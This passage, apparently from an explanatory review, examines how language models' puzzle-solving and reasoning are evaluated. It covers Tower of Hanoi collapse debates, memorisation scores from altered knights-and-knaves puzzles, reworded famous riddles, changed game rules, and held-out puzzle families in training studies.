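Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the river-crossing test to fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back repeatedly, and no actor is ever without their agent. Six pairs need only nine crossings this way, fewer than the eleven that three pairs need with a two-seat boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100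 pairs once the tests included only solvable puzzles. This is less surprising than it sounds because the solution is so repetitive, and it doesn't explain the original failure at three pairs.

Lawsen's second objection was that the models ran out of space on the Tower of Hanoi. A move takes about 10 *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the full list of moves for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. That is roughly 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen, and the limit for most of the models was 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have removed all puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the objection doesn't explain failures at eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen's revised argument is that models choose to stop early. In one output that Lawsen quotes,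 the model writes that it will stop "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that models deliberately cut their move lists short. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. If a model had deliberately cut a correct list short, the moves it did write would still be legal.

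Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small trial. This shows the models knew the algorithm. But the same program works for 3 disks or 15, so the test no longer measures the effect of size. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have reproduced it from memory.

Another explanation is that the models could work out the puzzle but made occasional errors, which add up over a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of error, random sampling, by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. Its accuracy still collapsed. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a model can make errors at a steady rate without random sampling.

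*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests the idea more directly. It keeps the puzzle at ten disks and varies how many moves the model has to write. It also labels the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution won't work. Accuracy still collapsed for long answers, and the accuracy curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit a constant error rate, though. If its near-perfect score on the 31-move, five-disk puzzle was 97%, its error rate was about 0.1% per move. At that rate, half of its attempts at ten disks should get past move 700, but they typically failed around move 100. Its moves must have become less reliable on the larger puzzle, perhaps because it could write out and check a 31-move solution several times while thinking, but not one with 1,023 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that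 models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so output length is at most part of the explanation.

The finding that an algorithm in the prompt didn't help is weaker evidence for checker jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained a procedure that produces each move directly, while the checker jumping prompt contained a general search that tries every legal move and goes back when stuck. A model that follows this procedure still has to do the searching, so its failure doesn't show that it can't carry out prescribed steps. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for the same two puzzles. It gives the optimal strategy and asks for each move and the resulting position, so the evaluator can tell whether the model chose a wrong move or chose correctly and lost track of the position.

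Newer models have shown the same general pattern. Utsho and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles that include the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping and river crossing. They report high accuracy on small puzzles and then a sharp fall, often by more than half. They assume that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so they take the sudden drop as a sign that the models rely on shortcuts. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, p^L, contradicts this assumption, because it gives a steep fall for a solver that follows the right method but makes rare slips. They also locate the "collapse" at the point where accuracy drops fastest, which almost any declining curve has. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro now have stronger successors, so the sizes at which they failed don't show what current models can do.

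## How is a test with changed wording or rules built?

A larger puzzle is usually also harder, so a lower score on it has more than one possible cause. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by keeping the size fixed and changing the text. They can change the names, notation or story but keep the logic, so the same reasoning still gives the answer. They can also make small edits to a familiar puzzle that change its logic, so the old answer becomes wrong. Researchers have run most of these tests on models from 2024 and 2025, which now have much stronger successors.

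### One puzzle changed in two ways

Xie, Huang and colleagues give an example with two islanders, Oliver and Jacob. Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight.

If Jacob is a knight, Jacob's statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, the statement is false, so exactly one of them is a knight, and that must be Oliver. Either way, Oliver is telling the truth, so Jacob is a knave.

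Surface changes, such as new names, reordered statements, or heroes and villains in place of knights and knaves, do not affect this deduction. As with the earlier saints and sinners example, failure on the changed puzzle suggests that the model relies on a method or a stored answer tied to the usual wording.

To change the logic, the evaluator replaces one word, so that Oliver now says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a *knight*. Jacob's statement still implies that Oliver is a knight, so Oliver's new claim is true and both are knights. A model that still calls Oliver a knight and Jacob a knave may be repeating the old answer. One such reply is weak evidence, because the puzzle has only three wrong answers and a model that errs at random would give this one in a third of its errors. The evaluator can test many altered two-person puzzles and check whether the old answer makes up much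 more than a third of the errors.

### The memorisation score

Xie, Huang and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a score. They take a set of puzzles, usually the ones a model trained on, make a small change to each, and count the solved puzzles that the model can no longer solve after the change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (solved − still solved after the change) / total

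Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves in their altered form. The score is the model's accuracy on the training puzzles multiplied by one minus its consistency. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3.

A low score indicates sound reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores 0. Unreliability can also raise the score without any memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle, original or altered, half the time. It will solve half the originals and fail half of those after the change, for a score of 0.25. Unreliability alone can't push the score higher than this, because a × (1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, is never more than 0.25. A score well above 0.25 is therefore good evidence of memorisation, provided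 the altered puzzles are no harder. Interpreting a lower score requires a comparison with unseen puzzles, for which the model has no stored answers.

In late 2024, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on puzzles paired with their correct answers. Some of the training included worked reasoning, and some gave only the final roles. Both kinds were *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce the given text, so the results may not carry over to RLVR.

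GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of its smaller training puzzles. On eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 0.5, twice the most that unreliability alone could produce. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, and higher when the logic changed than when the wording did. The models did fairly well with unusual names or reordered statements, but often failed when one statement changed.

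The researchers count the role swap, in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth, as a change of wording, but it was an exception. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama 3 8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. The researchers suspect that the models kept associating knights with honesty. They left the swap out of their main analysis because it is designed to work against that association.

Memorisation and reasoning also grew together. As training went on, Llama 3 8B's memorisation score rose, but it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. Suppose that early in training, a model solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails 90% of those after a change. Later it solves 95% and fails 60% of those after a change. Its memorisation score rises from 0.18 to 0.57, and the share of puzzles it solves in both forms rises from 2% to 38%.

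In tests on new puzzles, training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on the other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles. It had solved almost none before, and guessing would solve 0.4%. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer had at least one role wrong, perhaps because it learned from the roles that were right. GPT-4o mini improved only when a smaller share of the answers was wrong.

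A model with a high memorisation score may therefore still be able to reason, but its accuracy on its training puzzles overstates how well it does so.

### Famous puzzles in new words

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, changed the wording of two famous logic-grid puzzles, "Zebra" and "Einstein". Many websites print both puzzles with their solutions. The solver uses clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" to work out which person, pet, drink and so on belongs to each of five houses. With five categories of five items each, the solution has 25 cells.

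Each puzzle has 19 variants with the same logic. One variant only makes the phrasing of the clues uniform. Fifteen replace one to five whole categories, for instance drinks with hobbies, with three variants for each number of categories replaced. The last three keep the categories but replace every item in them, so yellow might become azure.

The score is the share of cells the model fills in correctly. A model that ignores the clues and places the five items of each category at random gets one of the five right on average, so the chance level is 20%.

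GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the original Einstein grid almost perfectly, but did little better than chance once every item had a new name. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, still did well with two categories replaced but got worse when more were replaced. In the partly altered puzzles, all its mistakes were in the altered rows. The clues tie the rows together, so a model working from the clues would be unlikely to do so much better on the familiar rows. DeepSeek-R1 was probably recalling the published solution.

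The open-weight models probably scored higher on the famous versions because they recalled them, not because they had a skill that failed to carry over to new words. They did about as badly on the renamed classics as on newly generated puzzles of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the best of them, filled in only 34% of the cells of new five-by-five puzzles correctly. A change of wording can only test whether a skill carries over if the model has that skill, so the evaluator should first try new puzzles in ordinary wording.

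New wording can also make a puzzle easier. Most models did better on Zebra after the researchers made its phrasing uniform, possibly because the original uses the passive voice so much. But each model tried each kind of variant only three times, so small differences mean little. One of DeepSeek-R1's better averages came from one good attempt and two poor ones.

### New rules for familiar games

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) altered ten familiar games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and the Tower of Hanoi. Some of its 5,250 puzzles are larger or more complex, some have a different form or different rules, and some have no solution. All 21 models tested, most of them from 2025, did worse on these than on 1,389 ordinary puzzles from the same games.

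Some puzzles combine several changes, so the researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of each. For each game, they fitted

accuracy = b + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + k₃x₃ + k₄x₄

where each x is 1 if the puzzle has a certain kind of change and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline b is the accuracy with no changes, and each k is the number of points that one kind of change adds or takes away. The estimates come from the open-weight models.

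The contrast is clearest in Minesweeper, where replacing the digits with letters lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, but changing what the digits mean lowered it by 30. Normally, each number is the count of mines in the eight surrounding cells. Under the new rule, it is the count of separate groups of touching mines, so a cell next to three mines that all touch each other shows 1 instead of 3.

Some of the 30-point drop may come from difficulty rather than habit. A solver program needed fewer decisions for the puzzles with the new rule than for the ordinary ones. But the models also had to work out which mines touch, and the solver's decision count doesn't measure that work.

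The Sudoku results are harder to interpret. Changing the form lowered scores by an estimated 23 points, and changing a rule lowered them by 14. The changes of form include replacing digits with letters and replacing the usual square boxes with irregular regions. Letters alone had only a minor effect, so most of the drop seems to come from the irregular regions. These change which cells constrain each other, so they are arguably a change of rule. The puzzles in the rule category, such as those that forbid repeats on the diagonals, also have more empty cells. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. When the researchers left out puzzles with more than one change, the estimated drops rose to 52 and 38 points.

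A model can fail an altered puzzle for reasons other than applying the old rules. The researchers had three language models sort 50 wrong answers from gpt-oss-120b, the best open-weight model in the study. Only 10% came from misunderstanding the puzzle and 8% from using an unsuitable method. Invented facts and impractically long searches were more common. The sample covers every kind of solvable puzzle in the collection, including the larger ones, so the share of misunderstandings may be higher among puzzles with changed rules.

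### Famous riddles made trivial

If an altered puzzle might be harder than the original, the added difficulty could explain any drop in performance. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by making puzzles easier. They slightly edited each of 97 well-known riddles so that the answer became obvious.

One riddle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by either 0 or 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their starting numbers must differ by a multiple of 3. The differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The edited riddle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and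 yellow ones can pair off until every chameleon is maroon.

The researchers also moved 64 of the trivial riddles to a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. The easy logic is the same, but the text no longer resembles the famous riddle. These are some of the results for the 64 riddles with all three versions:

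| Model | Famous riddle | Made trivial | Trivial, in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The last two columns give the best comparison, because the logic is the same and only the resemblance to a famous riddle differs. All nine models in this test did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. The written answers also show recall. Human readers found that 22 of o1's 97 answers to trivial riddles copied the famous solution almost completely and were wrong as a result.

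The way the researchers chose the riddles probably exaggerates the gap, though. They told the people editing the riddles to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try again if the models didn't, which lowers the scores in the middle column. They kept a version in a new setting only if the model that had rewritten it could also solve it, which raises the scores in the last column. Finalizing all the versions before testing any model would avoid both effects. Some of the gaps are also small in absolute terms, such as o3's five points, which amount to three riddles.

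Newer models made this mistake less often. On the full set of 97 trivial riddles, GPT-4o from August 2024 got 20% right, o1 from December 2024 got 60%, and o3 from April 2025 got 74%. The 2025 scores therefore probably overstate how often current models fall back on a famous solution.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants whose answers differ from the originals. The leading models were nearly perfect on the classics and much worse on the variants. The researchers also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the range of possible answers, for example by offering three choices. If a model solves a variant only when given choices, its difficulty may have been with the open-ended question rather than the logic. But a random guess among three choices is right a third of the time, so scores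 on the open-ended and multiple-choice versions aren't directly comparable.

Changing only the numbers in a puzzle can affect whether a model solves it. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a question they call "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered the question 60 times for each of four pairs of small numbers. It was almost always right with one pair and almost always wrong with another. An evaluator who had tried only one of those two pairs would have badly misjudged the model, so it's safer to make several versions of each altered puzzle.

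The researchers also asked control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. The models answered these reliably whatever the numbers were, so misreading or poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on the original question, but their accuracy still varied a lot with the numbers.

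### Checking an altered puzzle

When a puzzle has formal rules, a program can check that an altered version still works. The solver by Xie, Huang and colleagues tries every possible assignment of roles and counts the ones that fit. When changing a puzzle's logic, the program looks for a version with exactly one solution, different from the original's, so that a model can't score by repeating the old answer. If a change fails, the program tries another, up to 2,000 times.

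For some puzzles, no small change produces a valid new version. When the program could alter only one basic claim within one statement, it found one for every seven- and eight-person training puzzle but for only 76% of the two-person puzzles. A two-person test built this way leaves out about a quarter of the puzzles, and those that remain may not be typical.

A new rule also has to affect the answer. If a Sudoku's only solution under the ordinary rules happens to have no repeats on the diagonals, a model that ignores a new rule against diagonal repeats will still get the puzzle right. Liang and colleagues prevent this by using grids that have several solutions under the ordinary rules but only one when the new rule is added. These grids have more empty cells, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the rule.

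Someone has to read the finished prompts, because a solver can't find mistakes in their wording. For example, the published prompt for Binario, a game of filling a grid with 0s and 1s, asks the model to solve "the above star battle puzzle", which is a different game.

Riddles in everyday language often have no solver, so people must check them for second readings. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a riddle whenever a model found an unintended but logically valid answer. The Alice question assumes that all the children have the same parents. Nezhurina and colleagues also wrote a version about friends, with an extra sentence to rule out other readings.

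Difficulty is the hardest thing to check, because two puzzles with the same logic may take different amounts of work. In Hitori, the solver removes cells until no number repeats in any row or column. The letter version by Liang and colleagues uses a code that shifts with each row, so 1 becomes A in the first row and B in the second. A model has to decode the grid before solving it. The estimated drop in score was only 4 points, which could be chance.

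Liang and colleagues also found that the puzzles with unusual forms had higher *perplexity* than the ordinary ones, meaning that a language model predicted their text less well. But perplexity mostly measures unfamiliarity, which the test varies on purpose, so it can't be used to judge whether two versions are equally hard to read. Control questions like those about Alice's family are more useful. If a model can say which digit a letter stands for and apply a new rule correctly to a single cell, it is less likely to have failed the whole puzzle because it misread it.

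### Could the model be correcting a misprint?

Someone who knows the chameleon riddle might see "15 purple" and assume a typo. A model could reasonably do the same and give the "wrong" answer, since a person who types something very close to a famous riddle may well want the answer to the original.

The versions in a new setting show that the model can often do the easy reasoning and that resemblance to the famous text gets in the way. They don't show whether the model was correcting what it took to be a misprint, because a model doing that would also do better without the resemblance. The model's written answer is more informative, because a model that treats the change as a possible misprint can point it out and answer both versions. Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the old solution without acknowledging any difference.

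The objection is weaker when the prompt clearly marks the change. Liang and colleagues label many of their changes "EXTRA" or "WARNING", and their Sudoku prompt includes a warning that the irregular zones "are NOT regular squares". Their Minesweeper prompt explains the new rule with an example, and accuracy still fell by 30 points. The models may have found the new rule harder, but they had no good reason to think it was a mistake.

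A changed version of a generated puzzle doesn't look like a misquotation, because there is no famous original. When Xie, Huang and colleagues changed one statement in a knights-and-knaves puzzle, the result looked like any other puzzle from their generator. The memorisation scores of about 0.5 are therefore hard to explain as models correcting an apparent error in the wording.

For famous riddles, an evaluator can test the objection by giving the model each altered riddle twice, once as it stands and once with a note that the change is deliberate. If the note restores accuracy, the model can solve the riddle but misjudged what the user wanted. If the model still fails with the note but solves the riddle in a new setting, the famous solution is probably interfering with its reasoning. In a related test, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used prompts that encouraged more structured thinking, which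 raised accuracy on the altered puzzles but didn't close the gap with the originals.

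## How are whole puzzle families held out?

A reworded puzzle, or one with a changed rule, keeps most of the original. Holding out a whole family is a stricter test, but it proves less the more that family resembles the ones the model practised on. An evaluator therefore has to compare families before choosing which to withhold.

### Near and distant families

Two puzzle families can resemble each other in their rules, solution method, answer format, and representation (how the puzzle appears on the page).

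Testing a Sudoku-trained model on Latin squares is closer to a test with changed rules than to a test on a new kind of puzzle. A Latin square is a grid in which every row and column contains each symbol once. Sudoku adds the rule that each box must also contain each symbol once. In both puzzles the solver completes a partly filled grid, and the same deductions from rows and columns work, so the model only has to drop the box rule to solve Latin squares. It might still fail, since only 288 of the 576 possible 4×4 Latin squares obey the box rule, and a model that kept applying it would get the others wrong.

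Knights and knaves is much further from Sudoku:

| Compared with Sudoku | Latin square | Knights and knaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The same, without the boxes | Who lies and who tells the truth |
| Solving method | Mostly the same | Shares only trial and contradiction |
| Answer format | A filled grid | A role for each person |
| Representation | Symbols in a grid | Sentences in English |

The solving method is the hardest of these to compare. Trial and contradiction works on almost every logic puzzle, and a program can translate most of them into Boolean satisfiability, so all families look alike when described this broadly. Comparing the individual steps is more useful. Sudoku involves scanning a row for its missing digit, whereas Smullyan's knights-and-knaves puzzles can instead require working out what a liar's "if and only if" implies.

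Puzzle collections usually sort their families under labels such as "logic" and "games", but these labels don't reliably show how different two families are. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski and colleagues put mini Sudoku under games and knights and knaves under logic, which fits the comparison above. But they also put zebra puzzles under logic, although placing each item once in a table is arguably closer to Sudoku than to finding liars. The games category also includes the Tower of Hanoi, which has little in common with Sudoku.

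The same puzzle can also be labelled differently from list to list. The overview of *REASONING GYM* puts prime factorisation under algorithms, while an appendix to the same paper puts it under arithmetic. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the same library but class counting animals' legs as algorithmic, not arithmetic as in the overview, and counting rectangles as cognitive, not geometry. An evaluator who withheld "arithmetic" would therefore withhold different puzzles depending on the list.

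It is safer to compare every pair of families directly before training, and to withhold at least one near family and one distant one. Close relatives should stay on the same side of the split. If the training set includes Latin squares, Sudoku is no longer a distant family, even if it is labeled as one.

### One family, several, or each in turn

Holding out one fixed family takes only one training run, but the result applies only to that family. A low score could mean that the model learned nothing general, or that this family is unusually hard or unusually different from the others.

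Holding out several families reduces this risk. *RLVE* (2025), a study of training on large numbers of generated tasks, withholds 50 families and trains each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 others, with each set containing all the smaller ones. For all four models, scores on the withheld families rose as the number of training families grew. The researchers conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data. Scores may also have risen because a set with more families is more likely to include a close relative of a withheld family. Scoring the 50 families separately by their distance from the nearest training family would help to distinguish these explanations.

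When there are only a few puzzle families, an evaluator can hold out each one in turn. *LatentGym* (2026) has four games, including hangman and word ladders. It trains four models, each on a different set of three games, and tests each model on the game left out of its training. It also runs the original model on the same tests as a baseline.

*MindTopo* (2026) rotates through five spatial puzzles in the same way, then tests the resulting models on three more tasks. On the first, a 3D maze, the original model scored 18.4% and the trained models scored between 18.6% and 20.3%. On the second, scores fell from 19.6% to between 0.4% and 6.5%. On the third, the original model scored 0.1%, three of the trained models scored 4% to 8%, and one scored zero. A study that used only one of these tasks could have reported no effect, serious harm or a modest gain, depending on the task.

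The drawback of rotation is that each held-out family needs its own training run. Each run in *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of generated maths problems and puzzles, took about 12 hours on 32 high-end processors. At that rate, rotating through five families would take two and a half days, and rotating through all 40 of OMEGA's families would take 20 days. Rotating through groups of related families instead requires fewer runs and also keeps closely related families together.

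### An early model: SMART-101

Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Deep Neural Networks SMARTer than Second Graders?*, built an early test of this kind. They took 101 picture puzzles from a maths contest for children aged six to eight and wrote a program for each one that produces new instances, about 2,000 per puzzle. Each of the 101 is therefore a small family. They then split the data in four ways. These are the results for one network, which combines an image model with a language model:

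| Split | What is missing from training | Exact answer | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | The test instances only | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Answer | Every instance with the family's median answer | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Few-shot | All but 10 instances of each of 21 families | 15.2% | 25.3% |
| Puzzle | 21 whole families | 11.7% | 18.9% |

Whichever of the five options is closest to the network's answer counts as its choice, so guessing gives 20% in the last column. The network did much better than that on familiar families but no better than chance on the 21 held-out families, while children in the contest averaged 77%.

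The score of 0.2% on the answer split is less informative than it looks, because it is mostly a result of how the network gives its answers. The network had a separate output for each possible answer, and training never rewarded it for using the missing one. A version that produced a number on a scale instead got 16.3% exactly right.

In the few-shot test, ten examples raised the share of exact answers from about 11% to 15%, which Cherian and colleagues suggest may show quick learning. The evidence for this is weak, because always giving each family's most common answer would have scored 17.7%.

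Part of the 31-point drop from the instance split to the puzzle split may also come from a change in the output layer. The network had a separate output layer for each familiar family, but it had to use a single shared layer for the held-out families, since a layer for an unseen family would have been untrained. The networks are far weaker than current models, so the four splits are now more useful than the scores.

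### Transfer within and across categories

Stojanovski and colleagues tested transfer in two ways, using a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. To test transfer *within* a category, they trained the model by RLVR on several families and tested it on another family in the same category. They ran each 50-problem test three times.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
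| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% |

All five scores rose, but the tests are so small that some of the gains could be chance. The games result, which the researchers call "particularly striking" because the model had solved nothing before, amounts to about five correct answers over three runs.

For transfer *across* categories, they trained on one category and tested on others. Some of the results were much larger:

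| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Algebra | Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Games | ARC | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Algebra | ARC | 6.5% | 4.2% |

ARC is a set of tasks in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. Training on algebra or games made the model slightly worse at ARC, and training on logic made it slightly worse at games.

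If the labels measured distance, transfer should be stronger within a category than across categories. But training on algorithms raised algebra scores by 29 points, while training on other algebra families raised scores on a held-out algebra family by only 12. The two algebra tests are different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it doesn't support using the labels as a measure of distance.

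Transfer also depends on direction. Training on games raised algebra scores by 22 points, but training on algebra raised games scores by less than one point. The distance between the two categories can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. The difficulty of the games test might explain it. The test includes puzzles that were very hard for a model of this size, so even a useful new skill might not have been enough to solve them.

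The categories may also overlap. One of the ten families in a sample training set for the algorithms model is cryptarithms, in which the solver replaces letters with digits to make a sum correct. The overview of *REASONING GYM* lists cryptarithms under arithmetic. If the arithmetic test also included them, part of the 16-point gain from algorithms to arithmetic came from practice on the same family. The paper doesn't list the families in each test, so readers can't check this. Some of the larger gains may also come from learning the expected answer format.

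In the final experiment, the researchers trained on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested on two public maths collections. On the harder one, MATH, Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a similarly sized Llama model's score rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, both models gained half a point. The gain depended on the model as well as on the families.

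### OMEGA's three kinds of new problem

Sun and colleagues train on one or two families at a time because, they argue, training on a mix of unrelated problems hides the source of any improvement. Their 40 templates cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. Each template is meant to need one solving strategy, and a program computes the answers.

Each template also has a complexity scale. For zebra puzzles, this is the number of people or attributes, whichever is larger, and it runs from two at level 1 to six at level 5. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2. The in-distribution (ID) test had 100 new problems from the same levels.

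There are three out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, which the researchers call exploratory, compositional and transformative.

The **exploratory** test varies problem size, using 100 problems from level 3 of the same family. On zebra puzzles, the model started at about 30% and gained 61 points on the ID test and 53 on the OOD test. In geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 points on the ID test but only 8 on the OOD test. Averaged over the families, a related model with more mathematical training gained 51 points on ID problems and 24 on OOD ones.

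Adding harder problems to training didn't always help. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised the score at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left the score at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

In the **compositional** test, the model practises two skills separately, with 500 problems for each, and then meets problems that need both. In one pairing, it practises finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

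x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. Doing one task after the other doesn't work here. The first polynomial has one real root, 1, and the second has two, 2 and −2. A model that looked for shared real roots would find none and wrongly conclude there is no common factor.

After training, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills. On the combined problems, most gains were 6 points or less, and the pairing above showed no gain.

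Two pairings did better, and the researchers used them to test whether the choice of training family mattered. They kept the combined test the same and replaced one or both of the practised skills:

| Practised skills | Combined test before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon rotation and letter patterns | 5% | 20% |
| Polygon rotation and letter distribution | 5% | 10% |
| Basic geometry and letter patterns | 5% | 7% |
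| Common divisors and linear equations | 5% | 2% |

In the other pairing, which combined probability with the rank of a matrix, training on the original skills raised the score from 30% to 38%, while training on common divisors and linear equations lowered it to 12%. Since only the training families changed, this is good evidence that transfer depends on which families a model is trained on. However, the combined tests had only 20 to 50 problems, so the rise from 5% to 20% meant three to eight more correct answers.

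The low scores are less clear evidence of an inability to combine skills. Some combined problems need an idea that neither skill teaches. After practising polygon rotation and letter patterns, for instance, the solver has to count the rectangles that fit inside a regular 12-sided polygon, with their sides along its sides and diagonals. This requires noticing that counting rectangles between parallel lines resembles counting patterns in a string. Other problems barely use one of the skills. In one, a circle of radius 4 moves with its centre at (t, t²), and the solver has to find when it first touches the horizontal axis without crossing it. That happens when the centre is at height 4, so t = 2, and finding this takes almost none of the practised geometry.

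The **transformative** test uses problems from a familiar family on which the practised method should fail or take far too long. Scores stayed low after training, often at 0%. In one setting the score rose by 10 points, but the model's written solutions showed that it had used the old method on the simpler problems.

The old method sometimes still works on problems meant to require a new one. One problem asks for the number of paths across a 10×10 grid, moving only right or up, when a wall blocks all of the third column except the top cell. The intended insight is that the only choice is where to step from the first column to the second, which gives 10 paths. But the ordinary method of adding up the number of ways to reach each cell also gives 10 with little effort, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model found a new strategy.

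Training on the rank of ordinary matrices, meaning the number of independent rows, raised the model's ID score by 56 points but lowered its score on specially patterned matrices from 70% to 40%. One such pattern is a chequerboard of 0s and 1s, which has rank 2 at any size because it has only two different rows.

All of these results come from small models trained on 1,000 problems per run, so they are weak evidence about larger models or longer training.

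### Easy, hard and unseen tasks in one test

When a model fails on a new puzzle family, it helps to know whether it also fails on harder puzzles from the families it was trained on. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues tested both in a compact design. They mainly studied how different styles of worked solution affect learning, and they used supervised fine-tuning instead of RLVR, but the design would work for either training method.

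They chose two groups of tasks from *REASONING GYM*, and for each group made three test sets:

| Test set | Algorithmic group | Cognitive group |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Leg counting, number bases, matrix rotation | Cube rotation, rectangle counting, number sequences |
| Hard | The same three, with harder settings | The same three, with harder settings |
| Unseen tasks | Letter counting, prime counting | Finding a fact in a long text, a number-pattern grid |

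Matrices, for example, have up to 10 rows in training and 12 to 25 in the hard set. Each task has up to 250 test examples, so each group has at most 2,000. The researchers removed repeated questions before splitting the easy examples into training and test sets, then deleted any questions in the other two sets that also appeared in training.

On the algorithmic tasks, a model that learned to write short programs, which a computer then ran, scored 96.7% on the ID set and 63.7% on the two OOD sets combined. A model that learned to reason in ordinary prose scored 57.7% and 11.7%. The gap partly reflects the choice of tasks, since a program a few lines long can count letters or primes. On the cognitive tasks, the model that learned to answer without reasoning did best, with 61.9% and 44.7%.

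Combining the two OOD sets into one number was a mistake, because it hides the difference the design was meant to show. The combined score is a geometric mean, √(h × u), where h is the score on the hard set and u is the score on unseen tasks. A model with 5% on hard puzzles and 80% on unseen tasks gets √(5 × 80) = 20%, the same as a model with 20% on both, even though the two models have very different weaknesses.

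The published results also don't include the original model's scores on the unseen tasks. Gemma 3, the model in the study, could probably count some letters before this training. The scores are fine for comparing solution styles, but without that baseline readers can't tell how much of the unseen-task score came from transfer. Reporting the three sets separately, before and after training, would fix both problems with little extra work.

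### From puzzles to mathematics

A further step is to train only on puzzles and test on mathematics. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained one model on each of seven puzzle families and another on all seven, then tested the models on seven collections of maths problems. The families were Sudoku, nonograms (grids where the numbers beside each row and column show which cells to shade), cryptarithms, magic squares, zebra puzzles, knights and knaves, and deciding whether a network is connected.

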